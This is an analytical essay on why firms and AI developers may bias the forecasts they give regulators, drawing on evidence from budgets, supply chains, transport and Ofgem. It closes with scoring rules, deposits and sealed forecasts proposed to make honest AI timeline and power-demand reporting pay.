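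Claims about the chips behind Chinese models also depend on whether the speaker means training a model or running it. In December 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) wrote that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had to train its models on smuggled Nvidia chips. Nvidia's spokesperson later pointed to leading Chinese models optimised for Chinese hardware. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek runs its V4 model on Huawei chips, but that doesn't show which chips it used for training. The committee's and Nvidia's claims could both be true, although they support opposite export policies.

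Some Chinese commentators concede the lag is real. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, said it "could persist for quite some time", according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*. The admission is somewhat more believable than a boast would be because Global Times is a state newspaper, but Xiang gave no number of months that anyone could check.

### National forecasts of electricity demand

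Governments also forecast how much electricity AI will need, but the most important years in those forecasts are still in the future. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, produced one of the outside estimates for 2028 that Anthropic cited. Its highest figure is nearly twice its lowest, so a minister who wants new power plants and a minister who wants to keep household bills down can each accurately quote the figure that suits them. The clearest example of official doubt is still the Texas forecast, which ERCOT itself called too high.

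### Optimistic budgets

Economists have a much longer record of official budget forecasts. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European. On average, governments expected a better budget balance than they got, and the error was larger for forecasts that looked further ahead.

| Years ahead | Budget balance too optimistic by | Annual growth too optimistic by |
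| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 0.2% of GDP | 0.4 percentage points |
| Two | 0.8% of GDP | 1.1 percentage points |
| Three | 1.5% of GDP | 1.8 percentage points |

In the United States and Britain, the three-year forecast error was about 3 percent of GDP, roughly the size of their average deficits, which means both governments kept predicting that the deficit would disappear.

Part of this looks like sincere optimism. The errors were larger when the economy was far above or far below its long-run trend, so officials seem to have thought that booms would last and slumps would not. Some of the gap may come from budget targets rather than the economic forecast. Frankel notes that a government may publish a target knowing that spending will probably exceed it.

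The effect of budget rules looks more strategic, because a deficit limit gives a finance minister a reason to predict a small deficit but no new information about the economy. Euro countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3 percent of GDP. When a euro country's output was 2 percent above trend, its two-year budget forecast was too optimistic by about an extra 1 percent of GDP. A later paper, *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that most euro countries with deficits above the limit forecast every year until the crisis of 2010 that they would get back under it.

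Frankel's data give some reason to doubt that countries that joined the euro had more optimistic finance ministries to begin with. In the five years before joining, their growth forecasts were too high, but their budget forecasts showed no such bias. They had to show a low deficit to be admitted, so an optimistic budget forecast wouldn't have helped.

Not every government's forecasts are too optimistic. Canada overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps to avoid missing its target of a balanced budget. Chile's forecasts were not too optimistic even in booms, which Frankel attributes to institutions that have kept politicians out of the forecasting since 2000. Chile's record is encouraging, but it is evidence from only one country.

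### What regulations were expected to cost

*On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compares predicted and actual costs for 28 regulations, mostly American rules on pollution and workplace safety. The predicted total cost was too high for 14 of them and too low for only three, even though a regulator that wants more rules has a motive to predict low costs.

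An earlier version with 25 rules, Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost fell within its stated range or within 25 percent of a single estimate. The Environmental Protection Agency's forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution removed were too high for three rules, too low for four and accurate for four. Total costs were lower than the agency predicted largely because some rules removed less pollution than it had expected.

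New technology explains some of the other errors. In one case officials expected a limit on a chemical in beef to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers found ways around the problem and had to destroy only three. Agencies also have reasons to be cautious, because a court may strike down a rule if they underestimated its cost. They get much of their data from the industry they regulate, so a company's exaggeration can end up in an official forecast.

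Complaints can create a bias even if every original estimate is honest. Suppose ten rules will each cost $100 million, and an agency predicts $150 million for five of them and $50 million for the other five. The average forecast is correct. Companies then complain only about the five low estimates, and the agency corrects those to $100 million, which raises the average forecast to $125 million.

The sample is small and not random. Eight of the 25 rules used market incentives such as tradable pollution permits, which are rare, and the agencies overestimated costs for seven of those eight. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that regulators routinely understate costs to get their rules approved.

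### Did officials expect a discount?

None of the official AI figures comes with evidence that officials skewed it because they expected companies or legislators to discount it. The difference between capacity and shipments may be enough to explain Kessler's estimate. Politics is a more plausible explanation for the December estimate, but no published document shows what the government's analysts believed or how they thought anyone would react. Frankel's results don't show that officials expected their forecasts to be discounted either, since a finance minister who forecasts a small deficit to satisfy a budget rule gains most if people believe the forecast.

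The closest example of regulators anticipating industry's response comes from American rulemaking. Harrington and colleagues report the conventional wisdom that agencies propose stricter rules than they want because they expect to soften them after industry comments. Agency staff defend this as a way to make companies reveal their real costs. Another study they cite found that agencies had made cost-saving changes to all twelve rules it examined, though this doesn't show that the agencies had planned those changes.

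The agency exaggerates its demand here, but the exaggeration can carry over into its cost forecast. Suppose it proposes to remove 100,000 tonnes of a pollutant at $1,000 a tonne, and predicts a cost of $100 million. After complaints it settles for 70,000 tonnes, which cost $70 million to remove. If nobody updates the prediction, it is 43 percent too high, even though the predicted cost per tonne was right. Harrington and colleagues think that agencies often fail to account for such late changes, but had only anecdotal evidence.

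In the chip dispute, Gregory Allen, an export-control expert who supports the controls, told The Wire China that Nvidia had damaged its credibility in Congress and that he hoped officials would stop taking its numbers at face value. If officials discount its numbers, Nvidia will have a reason to start with higher ones next time.

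## Evidence from forecast sharing in other industries

If Nvidia gives officials higher numbers next time, outsiders won't know whether it expected officials to discount them or its own forecast had risen. Experimenters can learn more about senders' motives because they control what each sender knows. Other researchers have studied orders for chip-making machines, the costs of public works and the predictions of professional economists. All of this evidence comes from outside AI, and only a little of it shows senders exaggerating because they expect recipients to discount their forecasts.

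### Experiments with known beliefs

Cai and Wang (2006), in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, tested Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk in a laboratory. As expected, senders passed on less information when their interests were further from the receiver's, and average earnings were close to those in the most informative equilibrium. But senders consistently revealed more of the truth than the theory predicts. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar behaviour among Taiwanese participants.

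One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. Suppose the true value is 1 and the sender wants the receiver to choose 2. A naive sender reports 1. A sender who expects the receiver to believe the report says 2, and one who expects the receiver to subtract 1 says 3 to offset that. Hsieh and Wang sorted their participants into types by how many steps they seemed to think ahead. Their results are the best evidence here that some senders allow for the receiver's correction, although a person who simply likes telling big lies would send the same reports. Outsiders can't apply the method to a company, because they would have to know both the truth and how far the company wants to move the decision.

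*Trust in Forecast Information Sharing* (Özer, Zheng and Chen, 2011) uses a game that is closer to a power request. A manufacturer has a private forecast of demand and sends a report to its supplier, which then decides how much capacity to build. The manufacturer pays nothing for capacity it doesn't use, so it always wants more. In theory the supplier should ignore the report, but in practice manufacturers with higher forecasts sent higher reports, and suppliers built more in response.

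Özer and colleagues ran four versions of the game, and the one with the smallest effect had only eight participants. Leider, Keppler and colleagues repeated that version with 90 people at Cornell and the University of Michigan (*Replication Report for “Trust in Forecast Information Sharing”*, 2023). The manufacturer's forecast was between 100 and 400 units, and actual demand could be up to 75 units higher or lower. The supplier earned 15 on each unit it sold and lost 60 on each unit of unused capacity. A supplier that knew the forecast should therefore have built capacity for 45 units less than the forecast, and one that learned nothing about it should have built about 159 every time. The table shows the average behaviour that the Cornell results imply.

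| True forecast | Report | Capacity built | Supplier's best capacity if it knew the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 180 | 156 | 55 |
| 250 | 287 | 222 | 205 |
| 400 | 395 | 287 | 355 |

Manufacturers with the least demand exaggerated the most. Those with the highest forecasts could not exaggerate, because everyone knew that the maximum was 400, and their suppliers built 68 fewer units of capacity than a fully informed supplier would have. At both universities, suppliers added about 44 units of capacity when the true forecast was 100 units higher. Cheap-talk theory predicts that they would add none, and a supplier that knew the forecast would have added all 100.

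This experiment can't show whether the manufacturers expected a discount, since a player who always wants more capacity has a reason to inflate the report anyway. If each correction had provoked a bigger exaggeration, reports would have climbed over time, but Leider and colleagues note that the original data, which cover 100 rounds, have no significant time trend. The known maximum may have held the reports down.

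*Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016) describes an experiment in which two senders reported to one receiver, and only the senders knew their own preferences. Both senders exaggerated more and more as the game went on, until communication broke down. A regulator is in a similar position to that receiver when it hears from several AI developers and isn't sure what each one wants.

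### Orders for chip-making machines

Chip manufacturers tell equipment makers which machines they expect to buy long before they commit to buying them. The industry calls these forecasts "soft orders", and in the two main field studies the buyer could change or cancel them without paying. An equipment maker that starts work on a soft order may end up with a machine that nobody wants, but if it waits for a firm order, it will probably deliver late.

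*Measuring Imputed Cost in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Cohen, Ho and colleagues, 2003) covers one large chip manufacturer and one of its suppliers over 18 months from January 1999. Of 143 soft orders, the manufacturer cancelled 43 and changed the delivery date of another 76. It had good reason to forecast high, because a missing machine could delay a whole factory, while an unnecessary soft order cost it nothing directly.

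The supplier had kept no record of when it started each machine, so Cohen and colleagues estimated the starting dates and worked out which costs would justify them. The supplier behaved as if, compared with delivering a month late, storing a finished machine for a month cost three times as much and a month's work on an order that the buyer later cancelled cost twice as much. By their formula, a supplier with those storage and delay costs would start so late that it expected to miss the delivery date three times in four, even if it was certain that the buyer wouldn't cancel.

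Cohen and colleagues conclude that the supplier largely ignored the forecasts. This conclusion depends on their assumption that the supplier balanced its costs rationally. A disorganised supplier could also deliver late, and researchers using the model would mistake its lateness for distrust of the forecasts.

*An Empirical Analysis of Forecast Sharing in the Semiconductor Equipment Supply Chain* (Terwiesch, Ren and colleagues, 2005) covers 3,031 soft orders that one chip manufacturer placed with 78 suppliers between September 1999 and July 2001. Only 53.2 percent became firm orders. Suppliers took longer to deliver if the manufacturer had recently cancelled more of its orders with them or moved more delivery dates. The manufacturer also cancelled more of its later orders with suppliers that had delivered late.

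The directions of these effects are more reliable than the sizes the paper gives. It states that each extra percentage point of cancellations adds 1.59 days to delivery, but that figure matches only its estimates for industry booms. Its estimates for weaker periods imply about 0.14 days. It also states that a week of past lateness makes a cancellation 19 percentage points more likely, but the coefficient behind that claim implies a rise of only about 5 points for an order with an average chance of cancellation.

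Terwiesch and colleagues describe the relationship as tit-for-tat, in which each side punishes the other for its past behavior. But the buyer may have ordered extra machines from slow suppliers because it expected them to discount its orders, which is different from punishing them for being late. It would also have cancelled more orders if late deliveries had forced its factories to change their plans.

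The paper also counts every cancellation as "forecast inflation", although a buyer that honestly expected to need a machine would still cancel the order if demand for chips fell. The analysis accounts for the state of the industry, but industry-wide figures can't show what a particular buyer privately expected. The larger study does not independently confirm the smaller one, because both have the same four authors and cover the same industry over much of the same period.

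Recipients who discount a forecast can turn out to be right even when the sender was honest. Cohen and colleagues recount press reports that Boeing's suppliers doubted its forecast of strong growth in 1997 and couldn't fill its large orders. Boeing may have believed its forecast, but a year later, after the Asian financial crisis, the suppliers' caution looked wise.

### Railways, bridges and roads

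Bent Flyvbjerg has made the best-known case that forecasters deceive the public. In 2002 he and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects. Almost nine in ten cost more than forecast, and the average overrun was 28 percent. A later study found that new railways attracted only about half the passengers planners had predicted. Forecasts of road traffic were often badly wrong too, but they were not too high on average.

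Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that honest errors would include both overestimates and underestimates, and would shrink as planners gained experience. But they found that actual costs nearly always exceeded the estimates, and that the overruns had not shrunk in 70 years. They concluded that promoters were lying to get their projects approved. However, optimism also leads to underestimates, and it can last for decades if each project has new managers who think theirs will be different. Critics such as Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui also object to measuring overruns from an early estimate, made before anyone has settled exactly what to build, because some of the extra money then pays for a larger project.

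Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau showed that selection could produce the same pattern of cost overruns without lies or optimism. Suppose many possible projects would each cost $100 million, and honest engineers estimate half of them at $80 million and half at $120 million. The estimates are right on average. If the government builds only the projects estimated at less than $100 million, every one of them will overrun its estimate by 25 percent. Researchers can compare estimates with actual costs only for completed projects, so they never see the overestimates.

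Interviews come closer to showing what forecasters believed. The American planning scholar Martin Wachs reported that people who forecast costs and ridership for public transport told him they had been pressured to revise their figures until a project looked worthwhile. Their accounts are evidence of strategic bias in those cases, but they can't establish how much of a 28 percent average overrun came from that bias.

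None of these studies shows that promoters lowered their estimates because they expected officials to raise them. Researchers could look for this in Britain by checking whether promoters' own estimates fell further below final costs after officials introduced the allowance for optimism.

### Economists who want to stand out

Professional economic forecasters can have a reason to publish different forecasts even when they privately expect the same outcome. *Rational Bias In Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) models a market in which regular users of forecasts watch each forecaster's accuracy closely, while occasional users go to whoever did best last time. A forecaster who wants to attract the occasional users gains more from being the only one who is right than from being one of many.

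For example, suppose ten economists all think there is a 60 percent chance of 2 percent growth and a 40 percent chance of 4 percent, and those who turn out to be right share $100,000 of new business. If all ten predict 2 percent, each can expect $6,000. The first to switch to 4 percent can expect $40,000. Economists will keep switching until six predict 2 percent and four predict 4 percent, when each can expect $10,000. The split in their forecasts then matches the 60-40 odds, although four of them have predicted the outcome they consider less likely.

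Laster and colleagues tested the idea on 20 years of American growth forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters regularly stayed far from it. How far they stayed from it depended on their industry, consistent with the model's prediction that forecasters stray further when their pay depends more on publicity.

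This is good evidence that incentives affect published forecasts, but it doesn't concern discounts, because these economists were reacting to what their rivals would say, not to a correction they expected readers to make. The evidence isn't conclusive about incentives either, because economists in different industries may also have had different information or different views of which errors do more harm. *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann, 2005) showed that standard statistical tests can barely distinguish an irrational forecaster from a rational one who considers errors in one direction slightly worse than errors in the other.

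The desire for publicity could push forecasts of AI timelines earlier or later, depending on what other people are saying. When most commentators expect AGI in the 2030s, a researcher can attract attention by saying 2027 or 2060. The average of many such forecasts might still be accurate, but a regulator that consults only two or three prominent people could be badly misled.

### How much carries over to AI

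*Sharing forecast information in a supply chain* (Ren, 2003) found that firms are more likely to share honest forecasts over the long run if their industry is stable, they value the relationship, and exaggeration is fairly easy to detect. The first and third conditions are largely missing in AI, because the field is changing quickly and outsiders can't easily check a forecast about capabilities. This should make strategic bias in AI timelines stronger.

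The small number of developers should weaken strategic bias, because the AI Office can remember what each company told it and the companies expect to deal with the Office for years. Özer, Zheng and Ren (2014) found in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Information Sharing in Supply Chains* that the prospect of a long-term relationship sustained trust and trustworthiness among Chinese participants. But a developer that sincerely expects AGI within two years may care less about its credibility after that.

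Developers also report too rarely for an authority to learn much from their record. Suppose a developer's honest errors are typically about six months, and it also deliberately shifts every date three months in the same direction. The authority would need about 16 independent forecasts to distinguish this bias from chance with reasonable confidence, which would take 16 years at one forecast a year. By comparison, the chip manufacturer in Terwiesch and colleagues' study placed 3,031 soft orders in less than two years.

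The larger stakes should strengthen the bias. Leider and colleagues expected to pay their participants an average of $41.50 each, and people who wouldn't lie for that amount may lie for a billion dollars. In the model of costly exaggeration, if a decision becomes ten times as valuable to the sender but the deterrents to lying stay the same, the sender exaggerates ten times as much. Fines can rise with the stakes, but a person's dislike of lying probably doesn't rise nearly as fast. High stakes also attract journalists, rivals and whistleblowers, who make a large lie riskier for a company than for a student in a laboratory.

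However, repeated rounds of exaggeration and correction are less likely for AI timelines than for machine orders or power requests. A chip supplier could count the buyer's cancellations and decide how far to trust the next soft order. The AI Office has few outcomes from which to calculate a correction. This makes it easier for a developer to bias a timeline, but it also means the developer has no particular discount to offset. The developer might still expect officials to be sceptical and exaggerate a little more as a result.

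Power requests resemble soft orders much more closely. A data-centre builder usually depends on one utility at each site, the equipment takes a long time to deliver, and builders have often been able to abandon early requests at little cost. If utilities behaved like the equipment makers, they would wait for firm commitments and connect honest customers late. But a utility that can charge its other customers for an idle power line has less reason to wait than an equipment maker, which bears the cost of a cancelled order itself.

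## Rules that make an honest forecast pay

Buyers can usually cancel soft orders at no cost. An authority can give forecasters more to lose by making some of their money depend on the forecast. The evidence for such rules comes from mathematics and from the regulation of British energy networks. The examples involving AI developers and data centres use invented figures.

### Charging for forecasting errors

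Suppose a developer believes that its next model will cross a risk tier within a year with probability *p*, and tells the AI Office that the probability is *r*. At the end of the year the Office multiplies a fixed sum, the scale, by (1 − r)² if the model crossed the tier and by r² if it didn't, and charges the developer the result. As a share of the scale, the developer's expected charge is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

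The developer can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero only when r equals p, so the developer expects to pay least when it reports its belief. Statisticians call this proper scoring rule the quadratic or Brier score. To get a whole timeline, the Office could ask for the probability of a crossing by each of several deadlines and add up the charges. Settling all the charges on one day would also remove the incentive Hoga and Lehmann found to lean towards early dates.

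The rule guarantees honesty only if the developer cares about nothing except the charge. Suppose a report above 0.5 obliges the developer to install safeguards that cost $10 million. A developer that believes 0.7 can avoid them by reporting 0.5, which raises its expected charge by 0.2², or 0.04, of the scale. That increase exceeds the $10 million saved only if the scale is more than $250 million. For a developer that believes 0.55, the scale would have to be more than $4 billion. No scale can deter every developer just above the threshold, but misreports there also do the least harm, because an Office that chose its threshold well should be nearly indifferent between requiring the safeguards and not requiring them.

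Honest developers would pay too. With a scale of $250 million, a developer that truthfully reports 0.7 expects to pay $52.5 million, and would pay $122.5 million if its model didn't cross the tier. Few would stay in a voluntary Code on those terms. The Office could solve this by subtracting the charge that an independent panel's forecast would have incurred. If the panel says 0.5, the developer that reports 0.7 expects to receive $10 million, and one that copies the panel pays and receives nothing. A developer still does best by reporting what it believes, as long as it can't influence the panel.

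Developers could also cooperate to lower their combined charge. Suppose one thinks an event has a probability of 0.4 and another thinks 0.8. If both report 0.6, their combined charge falls by 0.08 of the scale whether or not the event happens. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, devotes a chapter to "arbitrage-free" contracts, which are meant to rule out such guaranteed gains. This matters for AI timelines because the Code lets its signatories forecast together.

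### Compensating a forecaster for its stake

*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) studies forecasters who care about the decisions their forecasts inform. In its example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless rain is likely, and the weather forecaster's relative owns the banquet hall that the mayor would otherwise rent. Boutilier's rule pays the forecaster an ordinary proper score minus whatever the forecaster gains from the resulting decision.

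The Office could pay the developer facing $10 million of safeguards that amount whenever its report triggers them, or charge it the same amount whenever its report doesn't. Either way, the developer no longer saves money by reporting 0.5, and even a small quadratic charge then makes an honest report its best choice. The second version is cheaper for the Office, but developers would agree to it only if they had to. Boutilier shows that a forecaster is certain to take part only if it expects to do at least as well as it would under its favourite decision. An authority with legal powers can ignore that condition, but signatories can leave the Code.

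The Office doesn't have to announce its threshold, as long as it promises to make the right adjustment afterwards, but it needs to know the developer's stake. Even a rough estimate is much better than none. If the Office knows only that the safeguards cost between $8 million and $12 million, and pays $10 million, a stake of up to $2 million remains. With a scale of $200 million, the developer may then shade its report by up to 0.1, compared with 0.22 if the Office had ignored a $10 million stake. Boutilier proves a general version of this limit on shading.

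In practice the Office would probably learn the cost of safeguards from the developer, which would gain by exaggerating it. A developer's stake also depends on what investors and rivals will do, and nobody can put an accurate value on that. The most useful advice may therefore be Boutilier's simplest, which is to ask forecasters whose interests match the authority's or who have little at stake.

A forecast can also change the event it predicts. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a Covid forecast. If officials impose social distancing when the forecast is for many cases but not when it is for few, their response can make either forecast wrong. The forecaster can avoid this by giving two figures, one for cases with social distancing and one for cases without it.

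But ordinary scoring rules can reward exaggeration even with these conditional forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of a serious AI incident is 30 percent without new safeguards and 5 percent with them, and the Office imposes safeguards if the first figure is above 40 percent. If the forecaster reports honestly, the Office does nothing and the forecaster's expected quadratic loss is 0.21. If the forecaster says 50 percent instead of 30, the Office imposes the safeguards. It can then score only the second figure, because it never finds out what would have happened without safeguards, and the expected loss falls to 0.0475. The forecaster gains by exaggerating even though it has no stake in the decision.

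Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't solve this problem in general. One of their solutions would pay the forecaster partly by how well the decision turns out for the decision-maker and partly by a proper score. Making a developer liable for incidents would have some of the same effect. A builder requesting power could forecast how much it would use if the utility connected 200 MW by 2028. The utility could test that forecast only if it built the connection.

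### Ofgem's menu of contracts

Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, limits what the monopoly companies that own power lines and gas pipes can charge. It sets each company a spending allowance for several years, and a company that spends less keeps part of the difference. *British Gas Trading Limited*, a ruling by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), explains that a company could therefore gain by forecasting higher costs than it expected.

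Ofgem's answer, the Information Quality Incentive (IQI), dates from 2004. It was a menu of contracts from which a company chose by submitting its forecast. A higher forecast brought a larger allowance but a smaller share of any savings, and it reduced an upfront payment that could become a penalty. Ofgem's *Incentives on business plans and totex submissions* (2018) includes part of the menu for transmission companies. The table gives the company's gain or loss in £ million when Ofgem estimates its efficient costs at £100 million.

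| Company spends | Forecast of 100 | Forecast of 110 | Forecast of 120 | Forecast of 130 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | **2.50** | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.38 |
| 110 | −2.50 | **−2.38** | −2.50 | −2.88 |
| 120 | −7.50 | −7.13 | **−7.00** | −7.13 |
| 130 | −12.50 | −11.88 | −11.50 | **−11.38** |

In every row, the company does best if its forecast matches what it spends. For example, a company might expect to spend £120 million. If it forecasts £100 million, its allowance is £100 million, it bears half of the £20 million overspend and it receives £2.5 million upfront. Its loss is £7.5 million. If it forecasts £120 million, its allowance is £105 million, it bears 45 percent of the £15 million overspend and it pays £0.25 million upfront. Its loss is then £7 million. A forecast of £130 million would raise the allowance again, but the larger upfront penalty would outweigh the benefit.

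The menu is equivalent to a quadratic score, because a gap of *g* million pounds between forecast and spending costs the company £0.00125g² million, whatever it spends. Ofgem could increase the penalty by reducing the company's share of savings more steeply as its forecast rises.

The penalty for forecasting too high was small. A company that expected to spend £100 million but forecast £120 million lost £0.5 million. In Ofgem's example from gas distribution, a company that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million lost £0.3 million. Under a stricter menu that Ofgem considered in 2018, the same company would have lost £2 million.

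The menu also rewards honesty only if the company can't influence Ofgem's estimate. If each extra pound in the forecast raised that estimate by 10 pence, a company that expected to spend £100 million would do best by forecasting about £122 million. Even with a penalty four times as strong, its best forecast would be about £105 million. This was a real risk because Ofgem built its estimates partly by comparing the companies' own submissions.

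Ofgem's *RIIO-ED1* (2014) reports how ten local electricity companies responded to the IQI, a version of the menu. They cut their forecasts by £700 million between their first and revised plans, and Ofgem then set allowances £1.3 billion, or 7 percent, below the revised forecasts. The first cut can't be attributed to the IQI alone, because Ofgem had also offered early approval to companies with good plans. Early approval was worth about £250 million to the one group that won it, and the others were revising plans that had failed to win it.

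The five groups that owned the ten companies still had forecasts 4 to 13 percent above Ofgem's final estimates, with UK Power Networks the furthest above. If UK Power Networks had privately expected to spend what Ofgem estimated, its high forecast would have cost it about £27 million on a budget of some £6 billion. That was probably too little to deter a company that hoped to influence the estimate. But UK Power Networks may have believed its forecast, and it attributed much of the gap to information that Ofgem obtained later.

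By 2018, companies in three energy sectors were more than halfway through their price controls. Ofgem found that their forecasts had been systematically higher than what they now expected to spend, by 1 to 23 percent depending on the group. It said the companies might have become more efficient or might have submitted inflated forecasts. CEPA's *Review of the RIIO framework and RIIO-1 performance* (2018) gives a third explanation for gas distribution. Safety officials had given companies more discretion over replacing iron pipes, but Ofgem's allowances still assumed the older, more expensive approach, so those companies could have spent less than their allowances without misleading anyone.

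Ofgem also changed the payments after the local electricity companies had submitted their forecasts. It had cut its cost estimates so far that no company would have earned a reward, so it raised the break-even point from 100 to 102.9 percent of its estimate, which made the companies about £290 million better off. The change could not affect forecasts already submitted, and because it gave every company an equal extra payment, it did not change which forecast would pay best. British Gas said that companies would now expect leniency in future, while Ofgem said they would stop trusting its rewards if none of them received one. Oxera's *Electricity distribution* reports that the CMA accepted that Ofgem could reasonably make some adjustment, but partly upheld British Gas's challenge and cut the companies' revenue by about £105 million.

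Ofgem changed its approach in the next round of price controls, which began in 2021. One option it had considered was a scheme used by Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, that lets companies with low forecasts keep more of their savings. In Ofgem's illustration of that scheme, a company does at least as well with the lowest forecast as with any other, whatever it expects to spend. The regulator therefore can't assume that a low forecast is what the company really expects to spend.

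Another option was to rely less on forecasts. Ofgem's *RIIO-2 Sector Specific Methodology* (2019) replaced forecasts of interest rates and construction prices with published indexes, which no company can bias. For other costs, Ofgem had proposed letting companies keep a share of savings only where it could estimate the cost independently. If it could do that for £600 million of a £1 billion plan and let the company keep half of any savings on that portion, the company's overall share would be 30 percent. Ofgem's *RIIO-ED2 Sector Methodology Decision* (2020) includes a "Confidence Dependent Incentive Rate" for local electricity companies and a separate incentive for good business plans.

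In 2019 Ofgem also said that it would take expected outperformance into account when it set investors' returns. Frontier Economics' *Incentive implications of Ofgem's outperformance wedge* describes an "informational wedge", the extra return that investors earn because a regulator with incomplete information sets targets that companies can beat. Reducing every company's return in advance is another uniform discount, and like the others it penalizes companies that forecast honestly.

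Companies and Ofgem still disagree about costs. Oxera's *Depiction of RIIO-3 Final Determinations* reports that Ofgem allowed 85 percent of the baseline spending companies requested in the latest round, compared with 84 percent in the one before. The similar cuts might mean that companies now add about 15 percent to their requests because they expect a cut, or that Ofgem keeps setting equally tough targets.

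### Deposits and minimum payments

Requiring a deposit lets an authority deter unlikely projects without making its own estimate of what each firm will use. Suppose a grid connection is worth $500,000 per megawatt to a builder that goes ahead, and the utility keeps a deposit of $60,000 per megawatt if the builder doesn't. A builder with a 10 percent chance of going ahead expects to gain $50,000 and lose $54,000, so it doesn't apply. One with a 60 percent chance expects to gain $300,000 and lose $24,000, so it applies.

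If the utility refunds builders that withdraw, the deposit costs them only interest, about $15,600 per megawatt over three years at 8 percent, and no longer deters the builder with a 10 percent chance. A single deposit amount also can't suit every builder. If early power is worth $5 million per megawatt to a rich AI company, a deposit of $60,000 per megawatt won't stop it from reserving sites that it will probably never use. A utility that keeps deposits when its own delays caused a project to fail would also punish honest builders.

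Charges for capacity can reveal more about a customer's expected demand than a deposit does. Suppose a utility charges $20,000 a year for each megawatt a data centre reserves and $100,000 for each megawatt it uses above that. The data centre should keep reserving until its chance of needing the next megawatt falls to one in five. The utility can then read the reservation as the level of demand that the customer expects to exceed one time in five. A minimum bill without a price for extra use is harder to interpret, because the utility doesn't know how much a shortage would cost the customer. Ohio's experience shows that fees and minimum payments can shrink requests, but not how much of the reduction came from removing exaggeration.

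Deposits are a poor way to make developers give honest dates for new capabilities. Before returning the money, somebody would have to decide whether the capability had arrived, and a developer that can choose when to test its model could delay the test until after its deadline.

### Medians, sealed forecasts and audits

If the AI Office goes ahead with the anonymous surveys that the Taskforce discussed, it could publish the median forecast, which is harder for one developer to distort than the average. Suppose five developers expect a crossing in 10, 12, 14, 16 and 18 months. If the developer that expects 12 says 40, the average rises from 14 to 19.6 months, but the median rises only to 16. If the developer that expects 16 says 40 instead, the median stays at 14. But if all five add six months to their forecasts, the median also rises by six months.

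The authority needs evidence of what developers believed. It could require each developer to seal its internal planning forecasts on the day it files its official one, and leave them with an independent auditor. The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that would no longer match if anybody altered the file. Two years later, an auditor could open the file and compare the two forecasts. The difference between them is the gap between what the developer reported and what it believed, so an honest developer surprised by events would pay nothing, and the authority wouldn't have to wait for the capability to arrive.

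A developer could write a false forecast to put in the sealed envelope. This would be harder if the sealed documents were ones it relied on, such as chip orders, hiring plans and the assumptions behind a loan, because falsifying those would disrupt its own business. Managers might respond by putting less in writing. Even so, sealed forecasts are probably the best remedy for bias in forecasts of AI timelines, because they don't require anyone to agree on when a capability arrived.

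Audits of this kind need large penalties or frequent checks. If a developer gains $10 million by misreporting and the Office audits one filing in ten, the penalty must exceed $100 million. If audits detect misreporting only half the time, the penalty must exceed $200 million. Audits suit training compute better than timelines, because a training run leaves chip logs and cloud bills.

### Letting firms bet on their own compliance

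*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies pay an entry fee and choose a licence whose value depends on later evidence about their models. A company that complies with the rules expects a profit, while one that breaks them expects to earn back no more than its fee and so has no reason to enter. The proposal covers tests of models for problems such as unfairness, but a utility could adapt it to forecasts.

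Suppose a utility wants builders that open more than half of their projects on time. Each project that opens on time multiplies the value of a builder's licence by 1.5, and each late one multiplies it by 0.5. A builder that opens half of its projects on time expects the licence to remain worth what it paid. For a builder that opens 80 percent on time, the expected value grows by 30 percent with each project. The utility doesn't need to know in advance which builders are more reliable.

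Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two groups perfectly only if any random mixture of forbidden behaviours is also forbidden. That condition rules out some natural tests of forecasts. If the AI Office required a developer's dates to be right on average, the developer could pass by forecasting some crossings a year too early and others a year too late. A rule that dates must be no more than three months too late on average would meet the condition, because mixing two sets of dates that both break the rule always gives an average that breaks it too. Checklists of several requirements usually fail the condition.

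The method also needs a lot of evidence. In an experiment with image classifiers, the regulator used 300 samples for calibration before the compliant model's licence rose to its maximum of 250. The non-compliant model never recovered its fee of 15. Large utilities receive enough power requests to assess builders as a group, but a developer that forecasts one tier crossing a year would need 300 years to produce 300 results.

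### When outcomes are slow or disputed

How quickly and clearly events settle a forecast largely determines which rule will work.

| Forecast | What settles it | Most suitable rules | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power needs | A meter, several years later | Forfeitable deposits, reservation charges, menus | Grid delays can make an honest forecast look wrong |
| Training compute | Chip logs, when the run ends | Audits, quadratic charges | Disputes over what counts as training; undeclared runs |
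| Capability dates | Tests and judgement, perhaps years later | Sealed forecasts, independent panels | Nobody may agree that the capability has arrived |

Delay weakens any penalty that depends on the outcome. If a developer discounts future money at 15 percent a year, a charge due in five years deters it half as much as the same charge due today. To compensate, the scale in the safeguard example would have to rise from 25 to 50 times the cost of the safeguards. A start-up might not exist by then, so the Office would need collateral, which again favours rich companies.

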